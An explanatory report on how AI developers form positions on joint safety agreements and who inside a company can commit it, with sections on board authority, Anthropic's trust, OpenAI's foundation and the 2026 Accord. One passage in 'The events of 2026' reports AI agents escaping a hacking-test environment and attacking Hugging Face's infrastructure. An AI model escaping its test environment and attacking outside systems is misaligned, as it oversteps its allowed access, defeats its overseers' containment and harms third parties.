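# How AI developers decide and coordinate their positions in joint safety agreements

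## What a joint safety agreement is and what a company must decide before joining

A joint safety agreement is a text in which two or more AI developers accept the same safety commitments, whether or not a court could enforce them. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. These companies compete for customers, staff and computing power, but since 2023 they have signed several such agreements, usually at a government's invitation. The convenor is the government, institution or company that brings the parties together and manages the text.

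Seven companies gave the Biden White House a set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. Apple later became the sixteenth signatory (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, which is a developer's own policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) followed in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the Union's compulsory law on AI.

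The latest of the four is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. It will also empower an internal team to check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the process.

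| Agreement | Date | Convenor | Signatories | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea | 16 at first, 20 later | Voluntary |
| EU Code | July 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 26 in August 2025, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter only | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with a binding law |
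| The Accord | September 2026 | US government | 6 | Voluntary, with no penalties |

A developer that declines the EU Code must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The Accord imposes no obligations on developers that decline it, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no enforcement mechanism for those that sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but House Speaker Mike Johnson's description of it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments is closer to its legal effect.

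Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four agreements in full. Meta refused the EU Code. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first three but not the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Position, mandate and authority

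A company's position is what it will accept, seek to change or refuse in a proposed agreement. Its mandate is the instructions and limits it gives its negotiators. Authority to commit is the legal or delegated power to make a promise in the company's name. A person may have a mandate or authority to commit without having both. For example, a policy director might have a mandate to accept outside audits and refuse a fixed delay before release but no authority to sign anything, while a chief executive might have authority to sign but no written mandate.

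Public statements give outsiders some idea of a company's position, but not its limits. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. Within days he signed the Accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. He may have changed his mind or read that clause as loose enough to accept, but the public record does not show which.

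Because the wording is loose, a company also has to decide what it would be agreeing to. The Accord does not specify who chooses the external auditor or what standard the auditor applies. A developer that is thinking of a consultancy with a week's access could sign it, and so could Anthropic, which has promised outside evaluators permanent access at the level of its own employees, but the two would take on very different burdens.

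### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists treat delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The agent may want something different from the principal and usually knows more about how the task was carried out. A principal can protect itself with a narrow mandate, regular reports, a right to approve the final text or the threat of dismissal, though all of these take time and attention. At least three such delegations affect a joint safety agreement.

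A board of directors is legally responsible for directing the company but leaves most decisions to its executives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the people who signed the Accord: the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and, for OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither that report nor NDTV Profit's mentions a board vote, which is weak evidence that none took place, since a board can approve something without telling the press. The case is odd because part of the promise falls on the board itself, through the oversight committee. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that each company "will aim" to have such a committee meet to review compliance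 by 31 January 2027, four months after the executives signed.

CNA's report also names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but anyone who wanted to hold the signatory to the agreement would need to know which legal entity Musk's signature bound.

A company can also delegate to an industry body, an organisation that developers create or fund to share information, set standards or speak for them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch one by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the plan, that SAFA would operate without government oversight. ETV Bharat, relaying the same outlet, adds that it would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and might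 test models itself. Because SAFA would act for three rivals, Anthropic could not make it adopt a stricter test if Google and OpenAI objected. All three would also be paying the people who judge their models. Each company therefore has to decide before joining how much judgement it is willing to hand over.

The remaining delegation is to the drafter, who writes the text and decides which amendments go in. For the EU Code, the European Commission gave that job to independent experts. For the Accord, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg shared a draft with the other executives before the meeting. The other companies relied on his draft but had not appointed or instructed him, so he was their agent only in a weak sense. The drafter chooses the starting point, and everyone else needs effort and goodwill to move away from it. A company that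 lets a rival write the draft can still refuse to sign, but refusing may have become difficult by the day of a public signing ceremony.

### How a company's signature differs from a state's

After signing a treaty, a government often needs its legislature's approval to ratify it, which is the act that finally binds the state. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and many other constitutions give parliament a vote. Ratification may come years after signature, and a legislature can reject a treaty that a minister has signed. Governments also conclude many lesser agreements without a vote, so in this respect they differ from companies only in degree.

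A company's pledge has no second stage of approval unless the company creates one, so an executive's signature may be enough. The process can therefore be quick. If the account NDTV relays is right, the Accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. But a pledge may also be made without anyone outside the leadership examining it first, and the few people who made it may be able to drop it just as quickly.

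A company may also strengthen its bargaining position by sending a negotiator who cannot sign the agreement. A diplomat can resist a clause by pointing out that the legislature will never pass it. A policy director who needs the board's approval can make a similar argument, but a chief executive with full authority cannot.

### Why a developer may want its rivals bound

A developer could adopt a worthwhile safeguard alone, but testing can delay a release, and the developer can lose sales if its cautious model refuses work that a competitor's model accepts.

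A made-up example shows when this matters. Suppose two developers consider the same safeguard, which costs each adopter 2 units of profit. A developer that adopts it alone also loses sales worth 4 units to the other. Each adoption lowers the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, a reduction worth 3 units to each company. If neither adopts, each gets 0. If both adopt, each gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. If only one does, it gets 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, and its rival, which gains from the lower risk and the extra sales, gets 3 + 4 = 7. Neither company will adopt the safeguard alone, though both would be better off if both did.

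More generally, let *b* be the benefit to each company from one adoption, *c* the cost of the safeguard and *s* the sales that a lone adopter loses. A company gains from acting alone only if *b* > *c* + *s*. Both companies gain from acting together whenever 2*b* > *c*. A joint agreement is useful when the second condition holds but the first does not.

One way to reach the joint outcome is a conditional commitment, a promise that applies only if named rivals, or enough of them, do the same. This protects a company from being the only one to sign, but not from a rival that signs and then quietly does nothing. In the example, that rival still goes from 4 to 7. So a developer that wants its competitors bound should care at least as much about who checks whether signatories comply as about who signs.

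Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies see their situation this way. In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes from the complaint in an antitrust case. The employees' statement does not prove any company's position. The pressure is also not always decisive, since Anthropic made its promise about outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

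A company may also favour a common rule because it already complies and its rivals do not, or because a voluntary text might head off a stricter law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already have internal safety teams, which suggests that at least one of the Accord's four layers added little to what they were already doing. We therefore cannot tell from the signature alone whether a company wanted its rivals restrained or was giving up very little.

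### The events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking tests on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. That same month Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models before deployment, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began to discuss one. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Three days later four paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI,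 Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company). Trump and the six executives signed the Accord on 29 September.

The evidence that the break-in led to the Accord is uneven. Amodei pointed to the break-in as a sign that existing safeguards were insufficient. But the people who spoke to CNN for Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* named Hassabis's proposal as the catalyst for the talks. They also said the talks preceded Amodei's essay, as did the sources of The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on the record on 15 September that the talks had lasted several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The break-in prompted much of the public pressure that autumn, but it is unknown whether the companies would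 have been talking without it.

### What evidence exists

Signed texts are the most reliable evidence. Trump published the Accord with its page of signatures, so we know what the six accepted, though the text doesn't show what any of them asked for and failed to get. Company policies, especially safety frameworks, let readers compare a joint promise with what a developer had already committed to on its own. Court filings contain dates and quotations that nobody else has collected in one place, but a complaint gives only one side's case. The claims in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* are allegations, not findings.

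Most accounts of what happened in private are press reports citing unnamed sources, and some are better supported than others. CNN and The Information each cite several people on the order of the talks, and Lehane's public remarks are consistent with what those people said. The account of how the Accord began comes from *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), which cites one source familiar with the matter. NDTV retells Gold's account, so it isn't independent evidence.

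Board minutes, negotiating mandates and successive drafts would answer most of the questions above, but none of the published accounts of the Accord draws on them. Governments withhold material too, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes for the US rules on frontier models. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting on 29 September, but his company did not sign. Without a mandate or a draft, an outsider cannot even tell whether Microsoft refused the text or was never invited to sign it.

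## Who inside a company can commit it

Under US corporate law, the power to commit a company starts with its board of directors. Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The directors exercise that power as a group, by a vote at a meeting or by unanimous written consent, so a single director cannot bind the company just by being a director.

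The bylaws, board resolutions and an internal delegation policy determine how far each officer, such as the chief executive or the general counsel, can commit the company. For example, one officer might be able to sign contracts worth up to $10 million, while larger ones go to the chief executive and the largest to the board. Companies rarely publish these policies. Dollar limits are also a poor guide to who can approve a safety pledge, which may have no price attached but still delay a product worth billions.

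### Actual and apparent authority

An officer has actual authority when the company has granted it, either expressly, as in a board resolution, or by implication from the job. A chief executive can hire a consultancy without a resolution, because running a company normally involves doing that.

An officer has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the company did, that the officer can make the promise. The officer's own assurance is not enough. Suppose a board tells its chief executive not to accept any fixed delay before releasing a model, but she signs an enforceable contract that includes a two-week delay. She had no actual authority to accept that clause, but the other party may still be able to hold the company to it because the company made her chief executive and never told outsiders about the limit.

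American courts generally accept that a chief executive can bind a company in the ordinary course of business, but they expect outsiders to ask about board approval when a promise is extraordinary. In *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers*, a 1959 case about a pension that a company's president had promised to a manager, a federal appeals court declined to set a fixed list of which promises are extraordinary. It considered factors such as the type of contract, the sums involved and the company's usual practice. No court has decided whether a pledge about frontier AI models is ordinary business for an AI company.

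A board can also later ratify a promise that someone made without authority, either by voting to approve it or by knowingly going along with it.

Apparent authority protects an outsider who would otherwise lose in court, so the doctrine has little practical use under the Accord, which is not legally enforceable. For a voluntary pledge, it matters more whether the signer has enough actual authority over staff, money and internal policy to get the company to keep it.

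### Why shareholders rarely vote and when the board should

Delaware law gives shareholders a vote on the election of directors and on a short list of fundamental changes: amending the charter, most mergers, selling substantially all of the company's assets and dissolving it. A promise to test models or admit an auditor would need a shareholder vote only if the company wrote it into its charter. Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions on AI safety at the annual meeting, but these are usually advisory.

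The law does not require board approval for most pledges either, although there are good reasons to seek it for some. The clearest case is a pledge that requires the board itself to act. Only the board or a bylaw can create a board committee, so a chief executive who promises one can commit only to asking for it.

A second reason to involve the board is the directors' duty to oversee the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to proceed because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, which was central to the business. An AI developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that model safety is just as central to their company. Directors who never saw a public safety pledge would then find it harder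 to defend their oversight if the company broke the pledge and an accident followed.

Directors should also see any pledge that would limit their own later decisions. A board may delegate many decisions, but it may not give up its responsibility altogether. If a developer promised to stop training a model whenever an industry body told it to, the board would have to consider whether it could still overrule that instruction. A promise to hold regular meetings with rivals doesn't raise this problem, though it may raise antitrust problems.

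### Directors' duties in a public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Under the business judgement rule, courts do not second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. Alphabet's directors could therefore accept an expensive audit because they thought an accident would cost the company more. Their decision would be harder to defend if they announced that the audit would permanently reduce shareholder value and that they accepted the loss for humanity's sake.

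Directors of a public benefit corporation can give that second reason. The company's charter names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against other interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things to balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company also warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to the filing text in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

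OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are ordinary corporations. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024, well before SpaceX bought it.

A public benefit corporation's duty to balance permits its directors to put safety first but does not oblige them to do so on any particular occasion. Delaware's statute protects an informed and disinterested balancing decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it, so the company could lawfully sign the Accord or turn it down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, cited in HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

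Enforcement is also narrow. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, not people harmed by a model. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, and in a listed company they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so its listing on 19 November 2026 cut the stake needed to sue from about $22 billion (2%) to $2 million.

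### The six companies compared

The table shows who holds these powers in the companies behind the Accord. Anthropic's row describes the company after the listing, and OpenAI's describes the structure it adopted in October 2025. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it now owns. The last column is based on the 2024 and 2025 versions of the safety frameworks.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who holds voting control | Who reviews safety | Who may change the safety framework |
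| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust: three directors, plus a fourth with a board committee's consent. Shareholders: three | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% on general matters | The board's safety and risk committee | The board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, as far as choosing directors goes | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Probably the chief executive, with that committee overseeing |
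| Alphabet | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Internal councils at Google and Google DeepMind. The board's audit and compliance committee oversees risk in general | Unclear |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | Senior executives. The board's audit and risk oversight committee oversees risk in general | Unclear |
| SpaceX | Shareholders | Elon Musk | Unclear. xAI planned to name staff as "risk owners" | Unclear |
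| Nvidia | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Nobody | Unclear | Unclear |

The unclear entries are concentrated in the last column, which matters most for carrying out a pledge. Outsiders know much more about who can replace these companies' directors than about who can rewrite their safety rules.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public purpose. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Anthropic (2026) says they are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026.

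The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing and generally lets it vote only on some of the directors. Those directors make up a majority of the board, so press accounts often describe the trust as controlling Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that the share lets the trust elect four of the seven directors.

The fourth seat is less secure than that. As HeadTopics describes the filing, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who would fill this fourth seat, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. HeadTopics is a repost and gets the founders' vote slightly wrong, but two other accounts fit its description. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. The Standard's *Who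 controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee.

A resolution needs four votes when all seven directors take part. If the trustees want Anthropic to leave a joint agreement they consider a sham, but the three directors elected by shareholders want to stay, the trust can replace its own three directors until they agree with it. The seventh director then has the deciding vote, and the trust cannot remove that director on its own. The founders can't force the outcome either, because they can't install a seventh director whom the trust hasn't nominated.

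The trust cannot give orders. It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it cannot sign or veto a safety agreement. It can choose directors who might do those things, but that is a slow way to influence an agreement reached as quickly as the Accord.

The arrangement was different when Dario Amodei signed the Accord on 29 September, because the listing was still seven weeks away. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of 7 October. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat, which would have given it a majority, was vacant. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. If that account is right and the same people were in place at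 the signing, Dario Amodei could have won a board vote on the Accord against all three of the trust's directors, provided the other two directors supported him. There is no sign that anyone opposed the Accord.

The trust can also lose its powers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. thezvi believes that after the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through a new class of shares, Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor cited by HeadTopics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only to a limited extent.

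People also disagree about whether the trustees are the right people. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and recent appointments support his view. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, after Bernanke. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. But the trustees' main job is to pick directors, and a person can be good at that without being able to evaluate a model. The trust's choices also affect safety work through the board. According to The Standard, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, so the trust elected every member of the committee that would most naturally do the Accord's oversight work.

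The trust may eventually become more powerful. When most of the co-founders have left, their special share will lapse. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would make it harder for a new owner to replace the directors quickly.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later built a business under it. In October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special governance rights rather than from the Foundation's stake, which was about 26% at the time of the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's.

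On paper, this arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's trust, because the Foundation does not have to bargain with a founders' bloc or a nominating committee. But when the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group. A Foundation director who thought OpenAI Group had signed a bad agreement would often have been reviewing a decision they had taken part in.

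The Safety and Security Committee is the main exception. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's. The committee can demand extra safeguards and stop a model's release. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured this rule before they let the reorganisation proceed.

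The committee can therefore enforce some safety promises that OpenAI's executives make, without waiting for an election of directors. It cannot make a promise in OpenAI Group's name, because it belongs to a different legal entity. To satisfy the Accord's clause on board committees, OpenAI could name the Foundation's committee and argue that it meets the clause's purpose. A strict reading would require a committee of OpenAI Group's board, and that committee might be newer and weaker.

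OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have the formal power to make a decision and still be unable to uphold it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. Anthropic's trustees would probably face similar pressure if they tried to install a board willing to give up a major product for safety reasons.

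### Founder control through share classes

The founders of Alphabet and Meta keep control through shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. If founders hold a fraction *f* of the shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founders have 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes. With 14% of the shares, they have 62% of the votes. They keep a majority as long as they own more than one-eleventh (about 9%) of the shares. Alphabet also issues shares with no votes, which let it raise money without reducing the founders' share of the vote.

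Anthropic's founders always hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters, regardless of how much of the company they own or how many new shares it issues. This vote comes from a single Class F share, which they hold through their company, the Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share. Four of the seven can therefore direct it, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing in June concentrated power in Musk.

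*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic to the New York Times. The newspaper's family trust holds a class of shares that elects about 70% of the board, and Anthropic's Class T share works similarly.

Anthropic also has non-voting Class N shares, held mostly by business partners. According to thezvi, the holders include Google and Amazon. Each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Google also competes with Anthropic, but this stake gives it no say in electing Anthropic's directors.

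A controlling founder's signature is unusually reliable in the short run. If Meta's directors objected to something Zuckerberg had signed, he could replace them at the next election. But he could also abandon the promise, and other shareholders couldn't stop him. Shareholders have had little success forcing Meta to act on safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted for years when activist investors raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

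Nvidia is at the other end of the range, because Jensen Huang co-founded it but his stake of under 4% gave him no control. A few weeks after he signed the Accord, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports that the board had met to discuss removing him, but its only source for this is one unnamed person. The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair.

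Huang's departure does not cancel Nvidia's pledge, because an officer who signs for a company commits the company. But his departure may leave nobody in charge of the pledge. Although Kress inherited the authority to carry it out, she did not make the pledge herself and is busy as both interim chief executive and finance chief.

### Who may change a safety framework

A joint pledge usually affects a company's work only through the company's own safety framework. If the framework lets a team release a model without an outside evaluation, a pledge signed in Washington will not stop the team from doing so. The companies partly acknowledged this in the Seoul commitments of 2024 by promising to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for carrying them out.

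Anthropic had the most demanding approval rule. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees could object to a change but not block it. The rule also did not prevent far-reaching changes. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause in some circumstances. But under such a rule, a chief executive cannot turn a joint agreement into company policy alone.

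OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives management more authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, probably including those about the framework itself. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI can therefore adopt or drop a joint standard faster than Anthropic can, unless the committee intervenes.

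Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Under Meta's framework, senior executives decide whether to release a model. In its vaguer 2025 framework, xAI stated that it intended to designate risk owners. These arrangements cover who decides about a particular model, not who may change the rules for all models.

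### Testing the signatures on the Accord

Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Brockman, as president, for OpenAI. They signed for their companies, not just as individuals, since the text IANS reproduces includes the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

All six could probably commit their companies to the Accord's first three layers. Setting up internal controls, authorizing a team to check them and hiring an outside evaluator are normal management decisions, though costly ones. A president usually has enough authority to make them too. If Altman or the board asked Brockman to sign, he had actual authority, and nothing public suggests that he acted without it.

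The fourth layer, unlike the others, requires a committee of the board. Zuckerberg and Musk had enough votes to get one. Amodei's company already had a suitable committee, or was about to. Pichai had no voting control and depended on Alphabet's directors, and ultimately on Page and Brin. Huang depended on a board that soon discussed whether to remove him. Brockman was furthest from the decision because he lost his seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and was not among the directors OpenAI named in 2025.

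Google and xAI each have a parent company, so it is also unclear which board is meant when their leaders sign. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose board is the one with independent directors and committees. xAI belongs to SpaceX. Each signatory also runs the parent company, but he could speak for it only if he signed in that capacity.

There is no public record of board approval at any of the six companies, and the accounts by Hindustan Times, IANS and Business Standard don't mention any. This doesn't show whether the boards voted. US securities rules require a listed company to report a major new agreement promptly only if its obligations are enforceable, and the Accord's are not. Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX could therefore all have held board votes without having to file anything about them, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed.

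### A checklist for judging authority

These questions can help an outsider judge whether a signatory could commit the company. Most have public answers within months of the signing.

1. Which legal entity did the person sign for, and does that entity control the models that the promise covers?
2. What office did the person hold on the day? If that person has since left, has a successor publicly taken on the promise?
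3. Does the text require anything that only the board can do? If so, look for a resolution, a new committee charter or a later statement by the directors.
4. Who can change the company's safety framework, and have they changed it to match the promise?
5. Has the company named someone below the chief executive who is responsible for carrying the promise out?
6. Has it committed money, for example by signing a contract with an evaluator or hiring staff for the internal team?
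7. Who could withdraw the promise, and would anyone else have to agree or even hear about it?

The last question is how durable the promise is. A company's promise can be fragile even if its signatory had full authority to make it, and Meta's is an example.

If a company signs an agreement but names no owner for it, sets no budget or leaves its internal policy unchanged, that suggests the signatory lacked the authority to commit the company. These signs mean little in the first few weeks, because hiring an evaluator or amending a policy takes time. The company may also have had the owner, the money and the policy before it signed. But if it had none of these beforehand and still has none when its first review is due, either the signatory could not commit the company or the company never meant to do anything new.

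## How a company sets its position and decides whether to sign

A company that receives a draft agreement first has to find out what it would change. No AI developer has published the working papers it used for this, so an account of the process has to rely on general negotiation practice for anything the companies' own documents don't cover.

### From a draft text to a mandate

Staff usually start by comparing each clause of the agreement with what the company already does and what its safety framework already promises. They then estimate what it would take to close any gap.

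A company needs to read the EU Code closely before deciding whether to sign, as Commitment 8 shows. It requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities for "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must describe the assignment in its safety framework and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer with a board committee and a named safety officer probably has oversight and ownership covered. It may need to create a new post for assurance, because people should not check their own work.

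How burdensome such a clause is also depends on how a regulator later interprets it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which is entirely about how companies should interpret Commitment 8, came out more than fifteen months after the Code. A company deciding whether to sign in July 2025 therefore had to guess how the commitment would be interpreted.

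OpenAI has published something like this comparison, an outline of how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code, which Daws (2026) describes in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. But OpenAI published it in July 2026, a year after announcing that it would sign and just before the Commission could start enforcing the rules, so the outline provides little evidence of how OpenAI made the decision.

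Such a comparison is useful only if the company works from the documents it compares. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic always does, because it wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as well.

After the comparison, the company can sort the clauses into those it accepts, those it wants changed and those it refuses. Suppose a draft asks developers to publish a safety framework, give outside evaluators access to all internal systems and stop training whenever an industry body tells them to. A developer that already publishes a framework would accept the first clause. It might ask to exclude customers' data from the evaluators' access, and it should propose replacement wording, since an objection alone gives the drafter little to work with. It might refuse the clause on training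 because its board can't hand that decision to another body.

The company also has to decide which clauses it would accept only as conditional commitments. It would probably attach conditions to a fixed delay before each release, which could reduce sales, but not to naming a risk owner.

A company also has to decide who can agree to which concessions. It might let its policy director agree to 14 days of outside testing before a release, require the chief executive's consent for up to 30 days, and take anything longer to the board. It should also decide what its negotiator may reveal, because if the drafter learns that the company would accept 30 days, the company probably won't get 14.

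| Step | Public evidence from AI developers |
| --- | --- |
| Compare clauses with current practice | OpenAI's outline for the EU Code, published long after its decision |
| Sort clauses into accept, change and refuse | The results only, in statements about signing or refusing |
| Decide what depends on rivals | Conditions in some safety frameworks and in chief executives' public proposals |
| Fix who may concede what | None. This step comes from general negotiation practice |

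### Putnam's two-level game

A negotiator has to satisfy both the other parties and the people on their own side who must live with the result. The best-known account of this problem is a political science paper, *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other while each also bargains with its own ministries, legislators, parties and interest groups. Putnam calls the agreements that a government could get approved at home its "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

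Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. He argues that the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies without the summit. But foreign pressure worked only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, although he privately favoured the stimulus. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder about its oil imports.

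Something similar could happen in an AI company. A head of safety who has lost an internal argument for longer testing might welcome a joint agreement that requires it. Dario Amodei tries to start a similar process inside other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. By his own account, after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But thezvi suggests that some recruits may name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

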